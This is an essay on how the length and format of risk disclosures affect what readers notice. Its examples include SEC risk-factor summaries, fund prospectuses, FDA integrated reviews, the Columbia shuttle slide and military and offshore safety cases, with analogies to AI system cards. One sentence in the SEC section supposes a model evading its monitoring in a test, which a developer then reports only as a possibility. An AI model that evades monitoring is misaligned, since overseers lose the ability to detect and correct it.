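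A rule that requires a summary for documents over 15 pages is most likely to shorten those just over the limit, which need shortening least. A company with 16 pages can avoid the summary by cutting one page. A company with 40 pages would have to cut 25, so it keeps them all and adds a summary. Even cutting that one page may not remove any risks, because tighter wording or layout also reduces the page count.

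Donelson and colleagues found that companies were most likely to shorten if they had recently received letters from SEC staff about other parts of their filings, or if they had a powerful general counsel (the company's top in-house lawyer). They infer that companies saw the summary as a legal danger, since nobody knew what the SEC would accept as adequate or how a court would treat it. A strong legal department might simply be better at cutting text, but fear of liability would also explain the copied sub-headings.

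For example, suppose a company describes 31 risks in full and puts ten of them in its summary. If one of the other 21 then costs investors a billion dollars, their lawyers will ask why management didn't consider it a principal risk. The company can avoid this question by copying all 31 into the summary or by stopping at 15 pages. As disclosure laws give AI developers more to lose from an omission, developers may reason the same way.

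It is less clear that the avoidance hurt anyone. Donelson and colleagues found no sign that summaries had improved the information available to investors, and the stock market's response to the shortened sections gave no evidence that summaries help or harm. But share prices are a rather insensitive test. Professional investors have a large influence on prices and may know about a company's main risks long before its annual report appears, so a summary could help thousands of amateurs without moving the price.

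### A summary, or links to the accounts?

An experiment with amateurs was a fairer test of the summary. According to *Connecting the Dots*, the American Accounting Association's short account of the study, 100 retail investors (people who invest their own money) spent an average of 19.5 minutes reviewing a modified annual report. Adding an SEC-style summary made no significant difference to how risky they thought the company was (p = 0.456).

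The researchers also tried two-way hyperlinks between each risk and the line in the accounts that it could affect. For example, a reader could jump from a warning about unpaid bills to the amount customers owed the company, and back. The links led people to assess the risk as higher (p = 0.007). Further tests suggested that this wasn't simply because the labels on the links made the risks more noticeable.

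The experiment was too small to settle whether the summary had an effect. If half of the 100 people saw the summary, the experiment could reliably detect only a difference of more than half a standard deviation. The dilution effect in the drug commercials was about half that size, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect of that size. A higher estimate of risk is also not always better, although the American Accounting Association describes the increase as appropriate in this case.

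Still, the links let readers see how large a risk was, which the summary did not. From a bullet point, a reader learns that customers may fail to pay, which most investors could have guessed. The linked accounts show whether the unpaid bills are worth 2% of a year's sales or 40%. In a separate test with 92 professional investors, the links made no significant difference, possibly because professionals already look up such figures. A system card has a similar gap between its description of a risk and the test results that show how large the risk is. Links between the two would probably help customers and journalists more than they would help the company's own specialists.

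Longer lists can also make a company look safer. In an experiment by Fanning, Agoglia and Piercey (*Unintended consequences of lowering disclosure thresholds*), some investors thought a company was less risky overall when the researchers added unlikely risks to a list of more probable ones. This is the same kind of dilution as in the drug commercials, and it gives investors a reason to want the minor risks removed. The 2020 rule gave companies no strong reason to remove them, because they could keep every minor risk in the full section and repeat them all in the summary.

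### Short prospectuses for funds

In 2009 the SEC began to let mutual funds send investors a summary prospectus of a few pages, as long as the full prospectus was available online. The economists John Beshears, James Choi, David Laibson and Brigitte Madrian tested the change by asking people to choose one portfolio of share funds and another of bond funds. Some received full prospectuses and others received summaries. People with the summaries spent less time on the task but chose much the same funds.

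Saving time without making worse choices is a benefit, but both groups chose poorly. The experiment showed this by varying how long people would hold their investments. Some funds charge a "load", a fee that investors pay when they buy in. With a load of 5%, someone who stays for ten years pays about half a percentage point per year, while someone who sells after a month loses the full 5% in that month. People investing for only one month should therefore have avoided loads almost regardless of anything else, but they did not. Beshears and colleagues calculated that these choices made sense only if people expected their portfolio to beat the one with the lowest loads by about 24 percentage points a year.

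The summary prospectus gave the fees near the beginning, so an omission can't explain this result. Participants must have overlooked the fees, misunderstood them, or expected unrealistically high returns. The drug facts box improved people's choices more, perhaps because it clearly showed which heartburn drug was better, whereas investors had to work out what a fee meant over a particular period. A summary prospectus could have spared them that calculation with one line on the cost of selling after a month.

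European regulators went further and prescribed the calculations. Since 2018, companies that sell certain investment products to the public in the EU have had to provide a key information document of no more than three pages, with figures for how the product might perform in good, middling and bad conditions. The original formula relied on the previous five years, and markets had risen for most of that time, so some products looked much too promising. Within weeks, the Financial Conduct Authority in Britain, which was still in the EU, acknowledged that the figures could mislead people and allowed worried firms to add an explanation. After Britain left the EU, the authority replaced the figures with a written description. When companies write their own summaries, they make different mistakes, which a reader may notice by comparing several, but a mistake in a compulsory formula affects every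 summary.

### The SEC reconsiders

In January 2026 Atkins asked for comments on Regulation S-K, which includes the risk summary requirement. In his speech the next month, he acknowledged that some companies had cut their risk sections to fewer than 15 pages, but said that many more had kept theirs and put a summary on top. He suggested that the SEC or each company could publish a separate list of risks that apply to almost every company, such as natural disasters, and that annual reports could refer to it. Alternatively, he said, a "safe harbor" could protect companies from liability for failing to mention publicised events likely to affect most firms.

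A shared list might shorten the section less than Atkins hopes. A third of the companies that Kingsley and colleagues examined put some risks under a "general" heading, and those companies listed just under five there on average. A company with 31 risks that moved five to a shared list would still have 26. Cyberattacks were among the most common "general" risks, but an attack could be the most important risk for a company that stores medical records.

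The Business Roundtable, an association of more than 200 chief executives, wants the SEC to abolish the summary requirement. It argues that the requirement has encouraged longer disclosures and that the summaries often just repeat headings. The evidence matches the complaint about headings, but the claim about length is harder to support because the pandemic could explain much of the growth in 2021, and companies near the threshold had an incentive to write less.

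The chief executives also want a broader safe harbor. In their example, a company warns that fire may damage its factory but doesn't mention that the factory has already had a fire. They think the company should not be liable for the omission, because risk factors are about the future and listing past events bloats them. But a past fire is good evidence about the chance of another, and it may be the only fact about the risk that an investor couldn't have guessed.

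The SEC itself took a stricter view in August 2021, when it brought a case against an education company over a data breach. According to Kingsley and colleagues, the company had described a breach as something that could happen when one already had. The sentence would have been the same length whether or not a breach had happened, so a limit on length would not have exposed the problem. An AI company could do the same by writing that a model "could" evade its monitoring after seeing it do so in a test.

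Lawyers are unsure how much a safe harbor would achieve. In *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Pushes Risk Factor Reform*, Foley & Lardner expects shorter filings and a lower risk of lawsuits, but doubts whether companies could count on protection from both the SEC and private investors. Without it, cautious lawyers would presumably keep their long lists of risks.

When the SEC reviewed its rules on executive pay, companies and their advisers complained about the burden, while investors were more supportive of the existing rules, according to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026). Investors did agree that the pay disclosures were often repetitive. Opponents of the SEC's wider programme, which includes proposals to let more than 80% of public companies disclose less, argued in October 2026 that it would damage confidence in US markets. Companies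 could address both sides' concerns by removing repetition and keeping the facts, but a page limit does not distinguish between cutting repetition and cutting facts.

The summary requirement remained in force in early December 2026. Fenwick's *SEC Publishes Spring 2026 Reg Flex Agenda* (2026) lists an October date for a proposal to "rationalize disclosure practices." Lynn (2026), in *Back to School Edition*, took this to be the overhaul of Regulation S-K, called the date very ambitious, and expected no actual changes before mid-2027. In November the SEC proposed new rules on executive pay, but its *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026) does not list the risk-factor provision among those it would amend.

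### A page limit with unlimited appendices

The rules for companies and funds did not limit the length of the full document. US environmental law now does, although the limit is looser than it looks. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the effects of major projects, such as pipelines and railways, before approving them. If the effects are significant, the agency writes an environmental impact statement. These statements resemble AI release documents more than annual reports do, because an official is supposed to use each one to make a particular decision.

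Regulations from 1978 set a normal limit of 150 pages for final environmental impact statements, or 300 for unusually complex projects, but agencies routinely exceeded it. The White House Council on Environmental Quality found that final statements from 2013 to 2018 averaged 661 pages. In June 2023 Congress wrote the same limits into law and added a two-year deadline for completing the statements.

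The limits don't apply to citations or appendices. A common official definition sets a page at 500 words and also excludes maps, tables and graphs. An agency can therefore write 75,000 words of main text and add appendices of any length.

Moving material to appendices helps a reader with limited time only if the agency is better than chance at keeping decisive findings in the main text. Suppose a statement has 600 pages, one of which contains a decisive finding, and an official has time to read 60. If the official picks pages at random, the chance of reading the finding is 10%. Now suppose the agency moves 450 pages to appendices, which the official never opens. The official then has a 40% chance of reading the finding if it is in the remaining 150 pages. If the agency chose those pages at random, they would contain the finding a quarter of the time, so the overall chance would still be 10%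 (0.25 × 0.4). If the agency tends to move awkward findings to the appendices, the official would be better off with the original 600 pages.

In 2025 several agencies adopted procedures that require an official to certify that the statement gives priority to the most important considerations within the page limit, and that anything it covers briefly or omits would not have meaningfully informed the decision. This makes somebody responsible for the cuts. But the certificate doesn't have to list them, so an outsider who wants to challenge it has to find out independently what is missing.

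The effect of the limits is still hard to judge. The council reported that agencies completed statements faster in the early 2020s than in the years before, but many of those statements were already under way when Congress passed the law. The two-year deadline may also have mattered more than the page limit, because the law lets a project's sponsor go to court when an agency misses the deadline. Neither speed nor length shows whether officials noticed more of the serious effects. To find out, someone would have to check whether the harms that occurred in finished projects had been described in the main text, in an appendix or not at all.

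Agencies had a good reason to write long statements, because opponents of a project could persuade a judge that the agency had overlooked something. In May 2025 the Supreme Court made this harder by telling courts to defer to agencies on the length and level of detail of their statements. It sided with a federal board that had approved an 88-mile railway in Utah based on a statement of more than 3,600 pages, which a lower court had found inadequate. If statements become shorter in the next few years, this ruling may be a bigger reason than the page limit. It removes some of the fear that leads agencies to add defensive material, whereas the SEC's 2020 rule left companies as afraid of lawsuits as before.

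### One drug review in place of several

A regulator can also shorten its own record of a decision. When a company applied to sell a new drug in the United States, a physician, a statistician, a toxicologist and other specialists at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) traditionally each wrote and signed a separate review of the evidence. The FDA published these reviews after it approved the drug. In 2019 it began to replace them with a single "integrated review", which the specialists write together. It has an executive summary, followed by an assessment of the main issues across all the specialties, with further detail in appendices.

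The FDA wanted to reduce repetition, since several reviews of one drug might each describe the same trial. It also wanted specialists to work together on the questions that mattered for approval, and outsiders to see more easily how the agency had answered them. These are sensible aims. A reader trying to find out why the FDA accepted a safety risk would probably prefer one document organised around that risk to five overlapping reviews.

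In *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2020, Matthew Herder, Christopher Morten and Peter Doshi argued that the FDA's new format would lose knowledge that the separate reviews had preserved, including each specialist's own analysis and any disagreement between specialists. They also questioned whether the format was legal. A 2007 law requires the FDA to publish an account of disagreements within the review team and how the team resolved them. It also forbids managers from altering a scientist's review once it is final, a rule that is hard to apply when no scientist has a review of their own.

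The FDA has maintained that the integrated review is as rigorous as the old ones and that reviewers can still record differing opinions. That may be true, but disagreeing works differently in the two formats. A statistician who writes a separate review has to state a conclusion anyway, and it goes on the record whether or not colleagues agree. In a joint document, a statistician who disagrees has to object to a draft that the rest of the team may already support. March and Simon's uncertainty absorption then happens inside the team, before there is any text an outsider could compare with the summary.

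The old reviews were also useful for purposes their writers hadn't anticipated. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues used FDA reviews to check what medical journals had reported about 12 antidepressants. In the journals, 94% of the trials appeared to be positive, compared with 51% in the FDA's own analysis. The figures differed because many of the disappointing trials had never been published or had been published with a more favorable result. An integrated review could contain the same figures, but only if it covers every trial in detail, not just the ones that settled the main issues.

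A separate review can add a dissenting assessment, as it did for Biogen's Alzheimer's drug aducanumab. In November 2020 the FDA consulted a panel of outside experts about it. One of the drug's two large trials had suggested a benefit and the other had not. In a briefing document prepared jointly with Biogen, the FDA's clinical staff were enthusiastic about the evidence, but an appendix contained a review by the agency's own statistician, who found no convincing evidence that the drug worked. Ten of the 11 panel members voted that the successful trial could not serve as the main evidence of effectiveness, and the other was uncertain. The FDA approved the drug in June 2021 anyway, on the grounds that it reduced a protein in the brain that might be linked to the disease.

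The panel might have reached the same view without the statistician, since the conflicting trials were already known. But everyone outside the agency could see that its staff disagreed and what they disagreed about. An appendix is a poor place for a decisive finding, but the dissent there was complete, and its author had not needed to agree on the wording with the people who supported the drug.

AI companies face a similar choice when several teams test one model, since they can combine the findings in one document or keep them separate. METR's passage on Claude Mythos 5.2 went into the joint system card. The Alignment Stress Testing team's critique for Claude Opus 4.6 was a separate document, as FDA statisticians' reviews used to be, but it was written for executives rather than the public.

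## Does a written memo serve decision-makers better than slides?

In many organisations, decision-makers hear about a risk in a meeting where staff show slides or hand out a memo. Critics of slides usually cite the space shuttle Columbia, which broke up on February 1, 2003, as it returned to Earth, killing its seven astronauts. One slide hid an important warning, but a memo might not have saved the crew, because managers had turned down requests for photographs of the damage two days before engineers presented the slide.

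### The last line of the slide

About 82 seconds after Columbia's launch on January 16, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing. No camera had a clear view of the impact. A group of engineers called the Debris Assessment Team estimated the damage with Crater, a Boeing model of how deeply debris penetrates the tiles that protect a shuttle from heat. Boeing had calibrated Crater with pieces of about three cubic inches, while the team's largest estimate for the piece that hit Columbia was 1,920 cubic inches.

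Crater predicted damage deeper than the tile itself, which could have exposed the aluminium underneath. According to the official account that Spaceflight Now reprinted, the engineers discounted this prediction because Crater had overestimated the damage in tests with small pieces and did not account for the tile's tougher lower layer. The argument from the tests holds only if Crater also overestimates the damage from a piece hundreds of times larger, and nobody had tested that.

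At 7 a.m. on January 24 the team presented its results to Don McCormack, who managed the engineers supporting the flight. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) reproduces one of the slides, with comments by Edward Tufte, a Yale professor known for his work on presenting data. The slide's title, "Review Of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration", referred to the choice of models, but a busy manager could easily have taken it to mean that the wing had a safety margin. Below the title were 11 short sentences, arranged to give the slide six levels of importance. The last line, at one of the lowest levels, was "Volume of ramp is 1920cu in vs 3 cu in for test".

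The foam had come from the ramp, a part of the tank. A reader who knew this could divide the two volumes on the slide and find that the foam was 640 times larger than the test pieces, though investigators later put the figure at 400. In the line above, the engineers described the flight as "significantly outside of test database", but they had used "significant" or "significantly" four other times on the same slide, with different meanings. Tufte suggested "Review of Test Data Indicates Irrelevance of Two Models" as a better title.

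An hour later McCormack summarised the briefing aloud for the Mission Management Team, which Linda Ham chaired, without showing the slides. He took about three minutes to summarise a 40-minute briefing, and the result was an example of uncertainty absorption. He mentioned "a lot of uncertainty" about the size of the debris and where it had hit, but he called Crater the "official evaluation tool" and did not explain how far outside its range the engineers had used it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that nobody asked a technical question or requested a paper, and that the official minutes left the subject out.

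### Slides in place of papers

The investigators argued that condensing an analysis to fit on a slide always loses information, and that a line's position on the slide can misrepresent its importance. NASA officials kept giving them slides in place of technical reports, and the investigators criticised the agency's "endemic use of PowerPoint briefing slides instead of technical papers".

Tufte (2003) went further in *Columbia Accident Investigation Board*, an online discussion of the report, and called PowerPoint "inherently defective". Boeing's engineers had written three reports with 28 slides in all. Tufte observes that the summaries and large bullets were optimistic while the lower bullets often contained doubts, in a passage that Wadler (2013) set as a student exercise in *Professional Issues Assessment 3*. Tufte's *PowerPoint Is Evil* compares the software to a drug with side effects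 bad enough for a worldwide recall.

Tufte based this on several thousand slides from many fields. Most were poor, and Tufte reasoned that either the software was at fault or nearly all its users were stupid. But people may also choose slides when they are in a hurry, and hurried work is often poor in any format. According to Tufte's *PowerPoint Does Rocket Science* (2005), the Boeing engineers had only two or three days.

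In 2005 a second group of experts, who reviewed NASA's preparations to fly again, also objected to slides. Tufte considers the two groups' experience with hundreds of NASA presentations probably the best evidence available. Both groups knew engineering and had read a great many slides, but neither compared decisions made from slides with decisions made from papers.

Tufte later reviewed a 33-slide presentation on the shuttle Discovery's fuel tank, before the shuttle flew in July 2006. He found that about ten slides' worth had almost no content and that units of measurement were generally missing. Yet he thought NASA had made a "reasonable and well-informed decision" to launch. If he was right about both the slides and the decision, people can decide well despite bad slides when they have good engineering work to rely on. *The Columbia Evidence*, a press excerpt on Tufte's website, reports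 that NASA sometimes banned slide briefings after the accident.

### What the managers already believed

On January 17, before any analysis had begun, shuttle managers were already saying they believed the foam posed no safety problem. Four days later Ham told her team that the damage was "not really a factor during the flight", since they could do little about it. Spaceflight Now's *Mission management team hardly discussed foam strike* (2003) concluded from transcripts of the meetings that senior managers did not believe foam could break open the wing.

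Engineers and lower-level managers made three separate requests for photographs of Columbia in orbit. On January 22 the US military began preparing to take some, but NASA cancelled the request within 90 minutes. Ham had asked several colleagues whether anyone had a "requirement" for images, but she did not ask the team analysing the damage. The engineers then believed they had to prove the images were mandatory, which they could hardly do without the images. They considered adding a slide about this to their briefing but dropped the idea.

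They had also put their case in prose. On January 21 Rodney Rocha, the team's co-chair, sent two managers a three-paragraph e-mail. He wrote that without better pictures the answers might range from acceptable to "horrible", with no way to narrow them down, and asked whether NASA could "petition (beg)" for outside help. The e-mail was clear and short, but it went to the engineering department, not to Ham's team. The next day he wrote a stronger one, calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible". He printed it and showed it to a colleague but never sent it, because he didn't want to jump the chain of command.

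Design expert Don Norman's *In Defense of PowerPoint* rejects Tufte's account of the accident. Norman agrees that the slide was terrible, but thinks it needed fewer words. In his view, the experts had wrongly concluded that serious damage was unlikely, so they considered the size of the foam unimportant and put it in small print. He believes the slide reflected their mistake rather than causing it.

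Norman is right that the engineers reached the wrong conclusion. On January 26, Rocha described the last part of their analysis in another e-mail, in full sentences, and he too found no safety issue. He mentioned Crater but not the difference in size. However, the engineers had stressed that difference aloud at the briefing two days earlier, and most of them still wanted photographs. So "no safety issue" did not fully describe what they thought, and a better document could have conveyed the rest.

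A single line might have been enough: "The foam was up to 640 times larger than anything we tested, so we cannot tell whether the wing is safe without photographs." David Glover, an advertising writer who read Tufte's website, proposed a similar warning in three bullet points. His version was much easier to understand than the original, but it described the foam as 10 to 20 times larger than the test pieces, which understated the size difference at least twentyfold.

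A long paper could also have buried the point. In the 2005 discussion, a reader named Will Judge complained that most professionals who use a word processor produce repetitive documents with misleading summaries and hard-to-find conclusions. Tufte replied that engineers should write concise reports, and wished that they "would just write sentences, with subjects and predicates".

Even the best wording might not have saved the crew. The slide was about tiles, but the fatal hole was in a carbon panel on the front edge of the wing, so even a perfect reader could have learned only that the analysis was unreliable. The investigators thought another shuttle could conceivably have rescued the crew if managers had recognised the danger by the seventh day of the flight. Engineers presented the slide on the ninth day, so Rocha's first e-mail, sent on the sixth, had a better chance of leading to a rescue.

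### Experiments with presentations

Farkas, who studies slide design, writes that Tufte "very nearly blames PowerPoint" for NASA's optimism, and lists several published replies. In one, a 2005 article subtitled "Slides Are Not All Evil", Jean-luc Doumont, an engineer who teaches technical communication, argued that Tufte judged slides as documents to read, when their purpose is to support a speaker. By that standard, it makes little sense to compare a slide's word count with a printed page's. The objection is weaker for NASA, where people e-mailed slides to each other and used them in place of reports.

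Experiments offer little support for the idea that slides damage understanding in general. In 2017 Samuel Moulton, Selen Türkay and Stephen Kosslyn published two experiments based on a business scenario. They randomly assigned people to present to an audience playing corporate executives, using PowerPoint, Prezi (software that zooms around a large canvas) or no visual aids. The audience rated PowerPoint about the same as plain speech, and Prezi higher than both. The experiments found some evidence that the format affected what people concluded about the business, but none that it affected how much they understood or remembered. Prezi's maker funded the research. No group received a memo, so the results don't settle the argument between Tufte and his critics.

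April Savoy and colleagues reported in 2009 that students retained 15% less of what a lecturer said aloud when the lecturer used PowerPoint, although they preferred those lectures. This matters for a briefing like the one on January 24, where the engineers explained their doubts aloud while the screen showed a reassuring title.

Slide design also matters. *Common use of PowerPoint versus the assertion-evidence structure (2009)* found that the software's default settings heavily influence ordinary slides, which tend to go against what psychologists know about learning from words and pictures. It favours slides with a full-sentence claim at the top and visual evidence underneath. Michael Alley and colleagues had compared sections of a geology course in 2006 and found that students remembered more when slide headlines were sentences instead of short phrases. In *Breaking from PowerPoint's Defaults*,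 Wolfe, Reineke and Stump consider the evidence for better slide design strong but write that it has been hard to get presenters to adopt such designs.

Students in these studies had to learn what a speaker was teaching, whereas managers reviewing a risk may need to notice the speaker's mistakes. A clear but mistaken headline could make that harder.

### Amazon's six pages

In 2004 Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, banned slides from his senior team's meetings. The company replaced them with written memos, which it later limited to six pages plus appendices. In *Working Backwards* (2021), the former Amazon executives Colin Bryar and Bill Carr recall that an essay by Tufte helped prompt the change. Attendees read the memo in silence for about the first 20 minutes of an hour-long meeting and then discuss it.

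Bezos argued that a memo is harder to write than slides because the writer has to work out what matters most and how the ideas are connected. In the Columbia analysis, for example, the engineers could write on a slide only that Crater "overpredicted penetration". In prose, they would probably have had to write something like "Crater predicts that the foam went through the tile, but we don't believe it, because the model overestimated the damage from much smaller pieces", which makes the weak point easy to see.

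Silent reading at the start of a meeting prevents executives from pretending to have read the memo, and it lets them all see the caveats before the most senior person speaks. They can also reread a difficult paragraph, whereas during a slide presentation they have to keep up with the speaker. At about three minutes per page, Amazon's readers have time for all six pages, but a 300-page system card would take 15 hours.

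There appears to be no controlled evidence that replacing slides with memos improves decisions. Amazon has been extremely successful, but it differs from other companies in many ways besides its use of memos. Its memo culture did not prevent the Fire Phone, which led to a write-down of about $170 million in 2014. Good memos can take a week or more to write, longer than the Columbia engineers had. A fluent writer may also win support for a bad idea. Bezos told shareholders that authors' names never appear on the memos because each one comes from the whole team. That may encourage cooperation, but it gives a dissenter no obvious place to disagree.

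### Board papers at Commonwealth Bank

Company directors usually receive written papers before a meeting, so they already have much of what Tufte wanted for NASA. Those papers did not protect Commonwealth Bank, one of Australia's largest banks. In 2017 the country's financial-crime agency accused it of more than 50,000 breaches of money-laundering law, and the banking regulator set up an inquiry.

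The inquiry reported in 2018 that the board and its committees had not adequately overseen or challenged emerging risks of this kind. It called for better information to reach directors, though some warnings had already been plain. Internal auditors had repeatedly rated the bank's money-laundering controls "red", and the board's audit committee had not pressed managers hard enough to fix them. The inquiry also described a complacent and collegial culture in which people were slow to criticise each other.

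A year later Australia's companies regulator reviewed seven large financial firms, including Commonwealth Bank, and found that important information about non-financial risks was often buried in long, dense board papers. Writing papers in full sentences and sending them in advance is therefore not enough if they are too long to read. The red ratings are a different problem, because directors can see a short, prominent warning and still fail to act on it.

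### Four differences between a memo and a slide

People who compare memos with slides usually change several things at once. The table separates four of these changes and includes the practice of Steve Ballmer, then Microsoft's chief executive. According to Tufte, Ballmer read the material before most meetings, then asked his staff to answer questions instead of presenting their slides.

| Practice | Length | Full sentences | Protected reading time | Room for dissent |
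|---|---|---|---|---|
| Columbia briefing | 28 slides in three reports, then three minutes of speech | Few | None in the meeting | Engineers dropped their slide about photographs |
| Rocha's first e-mail | Three paragraphs | Yes | None | Yes, but it did not go to Ham's team |
| Amazon memo | Six pages plus appendices | Yes | About 20 minutes | Mainly in discussion |
| Ballmer's meetings | Varied | Not required | Before the meeting | Mainly in discussion |

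Length matters mostly because time is limited. Three minutes was enough time to tell Ham's team that the foam was hundreds of times too large for the Crater model, but not to check the engineers' reasons for discounting the model's prediction. A memo of a few pages could have given the warning in its first line and then explained those reasons in enough detail for the team to check them.

Full sentences help most when a conclusion depends on several steps, since words like "because" and "although" show how the steps fit together. They help less with a simple fact such as "1920 vs 3", which would have been clear enough at the top of the slide with a label everyone understood.

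Reading time is the easiest of the four to provide and doesn't require a memo, as Ballmer's practice shows. It would help most where an intermediary summarises the document aloud, because the decision-makers would see the original wording. They could still miss flaws, however. Readers who searched a published heart study for discrepancies tended to find more when they took longer, but still missed most of them.

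Dissent has better experimental support. In 2006 Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues asked 135 groups of three to make a hiring decision. The groups could identify the best candidate only by pooling what each member knew. Groups whose members all started out preferring the same wrong candidate almost never found the right one. Groups that started with a disagreement did better, even when nobody's first choice was correct. Ham's team began much like the groups that agreed on the wrong candidate, and a well-written memo from engineers who had dropped their request for photographs would not have changed that. The engineers needed a way to bring the request to the team without first proving that it was mandatory.

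## Do safety cases find hazards, and does their length matter?

The engineers who wanted photographs of Columbia thought they had to prove that the pictures were necessary. A safety case reverses this burden by requiring the people who want to operate an aircraft, oil platform or reactor to argue that it is acceptably safe. British regulators have required safety cases in high-risk industries for decades, and some run to 800 pages or more. Despite this record, hardly anyone has measured whether a long, structured argument finds dangers that a short document would miss.

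### Claim, argument and evidence

A safety case contains a claim that something is safe, evidence such as test results and inspection records, and an argument that explains why the evidence supports the claim. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, guidance for operators of British military aircraft, warns that writers often neglect the argument and pile up evidence instead.

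Here is part of an invented safety case for a lift in a ten-storey office building. Its top-level claim is that nobody will be seriously hurt while using the lift.

| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The cables can hold a full lift | There are five cables, and any one of them can carry the lift when it is full | Each cable held twice the full load in a pull test |
| Staff will notice a worn cable before it breaks | Dangerous wear takes years, and inspectors look every six months | Three years of inspection records |
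| The brakes will stop the lift if every cable breaks | The brakes grip the rails whenever the lift moves too fast | Ten successful drop tests with an empty lift |

The test in the third row doesn't establish the claim, because the testers dropped an empty lift and the claim has to hold for a full one. Someone leafing through a folder of test certificates could easily miss this, but it is fairly obvious when the claim and the evidence are side by side. A worse problem is that the table has no row for a door that opens onto an empty shaft. A structured argument helps people check a hazard only after someone has thought of it.

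The argument also depends on how people use the lift. If a tenant starts moving safes in it, the old tests may no longer apply.

Real safety cases have many more claims, often several levels deep, and the evidence can be vast. Engineers therefore distinguish the safety case, which includes all the evidence, from the safety case report, which summarises the argument and refers readers to the rest. A good report is a layered document, a short text in which every claim points to its support in a longer one.

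### The fire on Nimrod XV230

Britain's Royal Air Force had flown the Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, for more than 30 years. On September 2, 2006, a Nimrod known as XV230 took on fuel from a tanker over Afghanistan. The crew had a fire warning within 90 seconds, and the aircraft exploded six minutes after that, killing all 14 people on board (Haddon-Cave, 2013, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*).

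The most likely explanation is that fuel overflowed from a valve during refuelling, ran back along the fuselage and seeped into a bay containing a pipe carrying very hot air. The design had been dangerous for years, and according to the Military Aviation Authority, it is at least as likely as not that no part of the aircraft failed.

The Nimrod's safety case, completed in 2005, was meant to find such flaws. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, did the first two phases, a Ministry of Defence team did the third, and the defence company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the official inquiry, quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

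The Military Aviation Authority lists several errors in the safety case. The writers relied on a fire detection and suppression system in the bay, but the bay had none. They stated that the hot pipe was used only during engine start, but crews used it throughout the flight. They relied on the pipe's insulation, which had gaps. They also missed the route by which overflowing fuel could reach the bay, although this had come up in earlier service.

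One estimate for the Nimrod put the likelihood of a leak from a fuel coupling at once in a million flying hours. In 1988 the fleet had about 30 such leaks a year. If the estimate was for a whole aircraft, that many leaks would have required about 3,400 Nimrods flying continuously.

Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the inquiry, published *The Nimrod Review* in October 2009. Its executive summary, reprinted online as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes how the safety case was approved. BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", and the fire hazard from the hot pipe was both. At the handover meetings, BAE Systems deliberately didn't disclose how many such hazards remained. The ministry's team failed to read the reports carefully, and QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of them. The ministry's team later rated the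 fire hazard "tolerable".

Everyone involved in the Nimrod safety case assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so they thought they were writing down what they already knew.

### "Paper safety"

Haddon-Cave concluded that military safety cases had created a culture of "paper safety" at the expense of real safety. He listed a dozen common faults, starting with length. Consultants padded their reports to justify their invoices and add what he called a "thud factor", and they gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Most of his other complaints had little to do with length. Outsiders wrote the documents without consulting the people who flew and repaired the aircraft, auditors checked procedures rather than substance, and the writers set out to show that an aircraft was safe instead of asking why it might not be.

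Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases" and gave six principles for them, which he repeated to nuclear engineers in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017). They should be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite". He still called safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that the ministry considered risk cases and rejected them.

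Cutting the Nimrod safety case to 20 pages would not have given XV230 a fire suppression system in the bay, or told the writers when crews used the hot pipe. But a short, compulsory front page could have helped with the open hazards. If it had stated that 40% of the hazards were still open, including a potentially catastrophic fire, the safety case would have been much harder to sign. The reviewers did get a short version, in the PowerPoint session "on a warm afternoon" where the sign-off took place, but BAE Systems chose what to tell them and left that figure out.

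### Eight hundred pages offshore

In 1988 the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea exploded and burned, killing 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry, recommended that every offshore platform should have a safety case. In *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*, Thompson and Taylor (2018) asked whether a document of more than 800 pages was of value to anyone. Both are consultants at ERM, a firm that advises on safety cases.

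Safety cases grew as they had to meet more requirements. The number of regulations rose from 17 to 41 between 1992 and 2015. A safety case must also be self-contained, so it has to satisfy each of the regulator's specialists, who had 19 separate assessment templates and guides between them. An electrical specialist may want diagrams of the power supply, while a process specialist may want the size of the opening in each relief valve. Other rules add room temperatures, windows and washbasins. A worker looking for explosion hazards has to get through many pages of other material.

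Thompson and Taylor would limit the document to major accidents and link to everything else. They also suggest a "light" version for the workforce, which would have the usual risks of a summary. However, they oppose a standard template because people might fill it in without thinking.

Thompson and Taylor give good evidence that insiders find safety cases hard to use. They don't compare platforms with long and short safety cases, so their paper is not evidence that long ones cause accidents. They call it "widely accepted" that writing a safety case during design makes major accidents less likely, but cite no study that measured this.

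### Scattered papers on the 737 MAX

Moving detail into separate documents has its own danger, as the Boeing 737 MAX showed. Two of these airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor.

The US Federal Aviation Administration invited experts from NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to examine how it had certified the aircraft. Their Joint Authorities Technical Review reported in October 2019 that the papers Boeing submitted contained no evaluation of MCAS as a complete function. Boeing had given fragments of information about MCAS to groups that had little contact with each other. It had also made the system about four times as powerful during development without updating all the papers. The panel thought the agency's specialists would probably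 have examined MCAS more closely if they had known the details.

Each specialist on the 737 MAX could have had a short, relevant document and still not have known what MCAS could do. Offshore safety cases must be self-contained, which at least puts everything in one place. But *Safety Case Development* warns that the volume of detailed analysis can make the main argument unclear, and that links between documents are hard to keep consistent. MCAS probably lacked two or three pages describing the whole system, with references to the detailed papers and someone responsible for updating them.

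### Leveson against safety cases

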